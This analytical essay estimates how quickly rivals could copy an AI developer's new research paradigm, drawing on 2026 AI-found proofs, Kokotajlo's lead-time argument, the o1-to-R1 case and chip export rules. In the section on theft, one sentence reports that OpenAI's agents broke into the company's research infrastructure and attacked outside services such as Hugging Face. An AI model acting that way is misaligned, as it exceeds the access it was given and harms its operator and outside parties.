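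According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company ran many copies of Anthropic's model in its own research system, on its own infrastructure. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system later improved the result twice. The proof builds on earlier human work. Four Stanford researchers who had settled a special case in August called it "a huge result".

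In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he doesn't know how much of the credit belongs to PSI's research system and how much to the model. If Anthropic's model could have found the proof after a simple request, PSI contributed little more than the choice of problem, and Anthropic could have made the discovery whenever it wanted. If the same model fails without PSI's system, PSI had something that Anthropic, the leader, lacked. Someone could find out by giving the model the same problem and computing budget without PSI's system, and by running PSI's system with a public model.

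Even on the less flattering account, outsiders can sometimes make a discovery before the company with the best tools. Aaronson was surprised that the conjecture was missing from the large set of results OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier, and assumed that OpenAI must have tried it. If OpenAI did, a start-up using a competitor's model succeeded where a leading company with its own unreleased models had failed. If it didn't, the leader had overlooked one of the field's central problems. Either way, a small team can be first by searching better or choosing a different problem.

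But PSI depended on Anthropic for the model, and a search for a new AI paradigm would be harder for a start-up for at least two reasons. First, no program like Lean could cheaply confirm that a new architecture works at scale, so the start-up might need money and chips from one of the companies it hoped to overtake. Second, Anthropic would have much less reason to lend its best unreleased model to a company trying to make Anthropic's models obsolete than to one proving a theorem about quantum computing, which doesn't threaten its business. Anthropic already limits Fable 5's abilities in AI research.

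## How soon would rivals have the same breakthrough?

A leader that finds the next paradigm benefits from being first only until its rivals have it too. They may discover it themselves or learn enough about it to copy it.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that scientific discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 discoveries made separately by two or more people. Most had two discoverers, and two had nine. Merton thought many discoveries credited to one person belonged in the same group, because other scientists had been working on the same thing and gave up when they saw it in print. Once a field has the necessary knowledge and tools, several people are usually close to the next step.

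Merton still thought that outstanding scientists made a difference. The physicist Lord Kelvin acknowledged at least 32 cases in which other scientists, about 30 in all, had independently made the same discovery as him. Science would probably have got these results without Kelvin, but only through the work of many people. Similarly, a developer with the best automated researchers might be first to many ideas but have few of them to itself for long.

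### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which mathematicians had tried to prove since the late 1970s. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the problem, which compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. If the rows of the table are a, b and c, d, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so the work of computing an n × n determinant grows only as a fixed power of n. Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists for computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications.

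Anthropic's model proved that the permanent needs at least about

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

steps, where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's model proved a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Because n^k is the same as 2^(k × log n), both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n.

OpenAI's paper appeared 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic's, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). OpenAI almost certainly didn't produce its proof in that time. Its system needed 88 hours for the Millennium Prize problem it solved in September. OpenAI's paper is 30 pages long and comes with about 440,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, whereas Anthropic's has 70 pages and 73,000 lines. OpenAI's paper also covers calculations that only approximate the permanent.

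It is less clear whether the two efforts were fully independent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, found the techniques similar at first sight. Both proofs compress a calculation and then finish with diagonalisation, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ in key steps. The similarities may come from a shared literature, since Anthropic's paper cites more than a hundred works, including a manuscript by OpenAI. Neither company has disclosed how long its model worked on the problem, and either could have heard that the other was close.

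OpenAI uses its log to date its result to 6 November, but 新智元 notes that the company has shown no evidence for this, and OpenAI leaves the question of priority to mathematicians. If the date is right, OpenAI had the proof for 17 days and published it within hours of seeing a rival's. The 3 hours and 47 minutes between the two publications would then measure how quickly OpenAI decided to publish. The discoveries could have been much further apart, or OpenAI's could even have come first.

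Other results from 2026 also had more than one discoverer. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system submitted papers on the same problem in quantum cryptography three hours apart. They had used the same public model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, in different ways. If copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas, anyone who pays to use it may make the same discoveries as its other users at about the same time.

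Such cases attract attention because the same discovery was made twice, so they don't show how often a discovery stays with one developer. They also concern problems that were already public. Everyone in the field knew the question behind VP ≠ VNP, and a computer could check an answer. Developers don't know in advance which problem the next AI paradigm will solve, so rivals would probably take longer to find the same paradigm.

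Automation shortens the time rivals need to rediscover a paradigm, even if they learn nothing from the leader. In the earlier example, each of four rivals would take 20 years on average to find a given paradigm. If the leader found it and kept it completely secret, the first of the four would rediscover it after five years on average. If each rival had ten times the research effort, that average would fall to six months.

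### How faster progress changes a lead

In the influential *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a leader could nevertheless pull away. He imagined several research projects, each of which can publish its discoveries or keep them secret. Every project can use its own secrets and everything that is public. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with, so it makes discoveries a little faster and adds to its secrets faster than the others do. It can get further ahead of the second-best project even if the rest of the world together does much more research.

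Kokotajlo thought leaks would not stop one AI project from pulling far ahead. Research might become 10 or even 100 times as fast, but leaks and spying would speed up only a little because they depend on people in companies and governments. Even successful spying takes time to pay off. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project would get far enough ahead to take over the world if it chose to.

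By January 2021 Kokotajlo had found a mistake in this argument and published a correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). The original had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Public research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from that wind, the distance between them grows only slightly, and at the higher speed the second car covers it in much less than three seconds.

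The effect is large. If a leader is 50 ideas ahead and the field finds 100 ideas a year, the lead is worth six months. Suppose that the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year, that each project's own research speeds up in proportion to the ideas it can use, and that a share s of the leader's new ideas comes from its own secret research. The rest is public. The gap grows only through secret research, so while the leader's stock of ideas grows tenfold, the gap becomes

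lead in ideas = 50 × 10^s

and dividing by 1,000 ideas a year gives the approximate lead in time.

| Share of the leader's new ideas that is secret | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 18 days |
| 10% | 63 | 23 days |
| 50% | 158 | 58 days |
| 90% | 397 | 4.8 months |
| All | 500 | 6 months |

Kokotajlo's wind example corresponds to the 10% row. After the correction, Kokotajlo concluded nearly the opposite of what he had originally, at least for a world where research remains spread across many organisations. Keeping a lead of several years through very fast progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

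How far this applies to AI depends on how much of the leader's progress is public. When Google published the transformer, most important ideas in the field were available to anyone. Leading companies now disclose much less. Anthropic, for example, made redactions to METR's assessment. A developer that keeps nearly everything secret is close to the bottom of the table, where the leader keeps its lead in time and its lead in ideas grows tenfold.

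A reader of the correction suggested that if leaks take as long as before while research speeds up, a secret stays valuable for longer relative to the pace of progress. If every secret reaches rivals after three months, they are missing 25 ideas when the leader finds 100 a year and 250 when it finds 1,000. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of the wind. These figures don't include paradigm shifts, one of which could be worth more than hundreds of ordinary ideas. For a paradigm shift, the time rivals take to copy that one idea matters most.

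### From o1 to R1

The best-measured case comes from just before AI did much AI research. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI disclosed that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but withheld the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days later and released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview.

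R1 performed about as well as o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model solved 79.8% of the problems on a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's December version of o1. The method was simple. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the model problems with known answers and rewarded it mainly for getting them right, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then published the method, so other developers could use it.

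OpenAI probably had the idea to itself for longer than four months. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*, which seems to have been an early stage of the same work. Measured from that report, OpenAI was about 14 months ahead of R1. A developer that uses a discovery internally before releasing it gets those extra months as well as the time rivals need to copy it.

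DeepSeek also had an easier task than a rival copying a new architecture would, because it could apply reinforcement learning to a strong language model it already had, DeepSeek-V3. Replacing the transformer would require training a new model from scratch, which takes more chips and time. But people did most of DeepSeek's research, and a rival with good research automation should be able to work through the possible training methods much faster.

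### How ideas spread when AI does the research

Ideas spread most easily through publication, and automation helps others build on a published idea faster. In a paper dated 25 October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, an assumption about how slow every algorithm for a basic problem in logic must be. By 28 October, Anthropic had released its own paper and two other researchers had posted simpler proofs, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic may have been working on the problem already, but the other two were explicitly following up on OpenAI's paper. Three days is very fast for a field where experts may spend months understanding a major proof.

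But automation may also give companies less reason to publish. They let researchers publish partly because good researchers want recognition and might otherwise leave, which isn't a concern with AI systems. The companies' willingness to release mathematical proofs is a poor guide to whether they would publish a new training method, which would be worth far more to a competitor.

Staff moves should matter less for a similar reason. AI agents do not change employers, and if they write the code and run the experiments, fewer people need to know exactly how a method works. But people still choose the directions of research, and the main idea behind a paradigm shift can be short. For example, the advice to reward the model for correct answers and let it think for longer would have been valuable in early 2024. In the past, a company that hired someone with such an idea also needed that person's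 skill to make it work. Now its agents might supply much of that skill, so each leak could be more valuable to a rival, even if there are fewer of them.

Rivals can also learn from a model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This passes on some of the better model's abilities without revealing how it acquired them. Distillation requires access to the better model, so a leader can limit it by keeping its best systems for itself. The think tank IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models that companies use internally and those they sell. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet", relying on investors' money while they keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI and Anthropic would find that expensive, because sales help pay for their chips.

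Theft could give a rival the whole system at once. A rival that stole the parameters of a model that does AI research well would gain automated researchers as well as a product, though it could run only as many as its chips allowed. AI is also getting better at breaking into computers. IFP recounts that when OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July, they also attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Thieves with similar agents might steal secrets faster than Kokotajlo expected in 2019. Defenders can use the same agents to find weaknesses first, so it is unclear whether theft will become easier overall. IFP wants the US Department of War, intelligence agencies, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and federally funded research centres to agree on standards for protecting model parameters and test them in a government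 facility.

### Knowing that something is possible

Sometimes rivals need only a hint. The September proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's system proved that a three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point at which the equations break down, in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. The effort used up to 10,000 agents, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, and probably cost millions of dollars. OpenAI announced the proof a week after starting.

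Twelve hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced solutions to several closely related problems, which he found with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and a variety of AI models. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was public. One of its researchers, Sébastien Bubeck, said the model had solved one of the related problems by entirely different means. TNW, which reported the denial, could not verify the competing accounts. Quanta Magazine points out that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematician Diego Córdoba and others, which might explain a shared method even if neither team saw the other's work.

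OpenAI says a rumour was enough to start the search. A company that hears such a rumour may conclude, without learning the method, that current AI could solve the problem and that the attempt is worth risking millions of dollars of computing. Before automation, such a company would have had to find experts and persuade them to drop what they were doing.

A hint about method helps even more. In the earlier example, a rival with ten times its original effort would find a given paradigm after two years on average. If it learns something that rules out nine tenths of the directions it would otherwise have tried, the average falls to about two and a half months. OpenAI gave rivals such a hint in 2024 when it disclosed that o1 improved with more time to think.

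Reconstructing an AI method from hints is still harder than this calculation suggests. In Owen and Bye's test, even the two models that had probably seen the technique could not fully reproduce it. People with the same models might do better, but whether an idea in AI works usually depends on many details. The table compares the cases where a second team followed closely.

| Result | Time between the first and second release | What the second team had to go on |
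|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024–2025 | 130 days | A public model and a partial description |
| Quantum cryptography, July 2026 | 3 hours | The same public AI model |
| Fluid equations, September 2026 (related results) | 12 hours | Rumours, by OpenAI's account |
| Exponential-time hypothesis, October 2026 | At most 3 days | The published proof, and possibly its own work |
| VP ≠ VNP, November 2026 | 3 hours 47 minutes | Almost certainly a proof of its own |

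The four cases from 2026 suggest that understanding a new AI paradigm may soon take up only a small part of the time rivals need to copy it. They are not direct evidence that rivals could copy one within days, because in mathematics the proof is the finished product. A developer that understands a new way to build AI must still test it at several sizes and train a large model, which can take months however quickly its agents read and write code.

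### Chips and copying time

If most of the copying time goes into experiments and training, a rival's supply of chips largely determines how long copying takes. The US government is trying to restrict that supply for Chinese developers, who had been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

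The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects to need a year or more between major releases if it loses this access entirely, double the present interval. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot may find other chips or make better use of the ones it has. As a rough estimate, if rivals discover new methods at random times and Moonshot can include each one in its next major release, the average wait between a discovery and that release would rise from about three months to six.

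The rule slows copying for only some of the leader's rivals. It doesn't affect American competitors with large data centres of their own, and it could even help them, since Chinese developers publish methods that everyone can use, as DeepSeek did with R1. But if a lack of chips leads to fewer such publications, the field has less public research to draw on, and in Kokotajlo's terms the wind that pushes every developer gets weaker. The leader would then keep more of its lead, measured in time.

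### How long the leader has a paradigm to itself

Whether a given copying time is long or short depends on how often new paradigms arrive. Let D be the time rivals need to copy one and T the interval between one shift and the next. If the leader finds every shift and they come at regular intervals, the share of the time in which the leader has a paradigm that nobody else has is

exclusive share = D / T, up to a maximum of 100%

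| Interval between shifts | Rivals copy in 2 weeks | Rivals copy in 3 months | Rivals copy in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 1 year | 4% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 months | 8% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 months | 15% | 100% | 100% |

The six best-known shifts from 2012 to 2024 came about two years apart. If rivals had taken three months to copy each one, a leader that found all six would have had exclusive use of a new method for an eighth of the time. If automation brought a shift every three months and copying still took three months, rivals would finish copying each method just as the leader found the next, so the leader would always have one they lacked. At one shift a month, rivals would always be three behind, unless they could skip the older methods and copy only the newest.

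Real shifts would arrive irregularly. If they come at random, the leader has exclusive use of the latest shift for a share 1 − e^(−D/T) of the time, where D is the rivals' delay and T is the average time between shifts. Randomness makes little difference when shifts are rare, but when D and T are both three months, it lowers the share from 100% to 63%, because rivals sometimes catch up during a long wait. The leader would also have to keep finding the shifts first. If shifts came regularly every three months and it had a 50% chance of finding each one first, it would have exclusive use only half of the time, and a rival would be ahead for the other half.

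The calculation also assumes that copying doesn't get faster. If automation made both discovery and copying ten times as fast, shifts would come about every ten weeks and rivals would copy them in about nine days. The leader would still have exclusive use of the latest shift for an eighth of the time. Automation increases that share only if it speeds up discovery more than copying.

Training a large model takes time that AI agents can't easily save, which would keep copying slow. But the discoverer must also train a large model before it can benefit, so paradigm shifts can't follow one another much faster than developers can build on them. Copiers also avoid the failed experiments, and the test by Owen and Bye suggests that models are somewhat better at rebuilding a known technique than at inventing one. Both favour faster copying, as long as rivals know what to copy. The leader's best chance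 of staying ahead may therefore be to use a new paradigm internally for months before outsiders learn that it exists.
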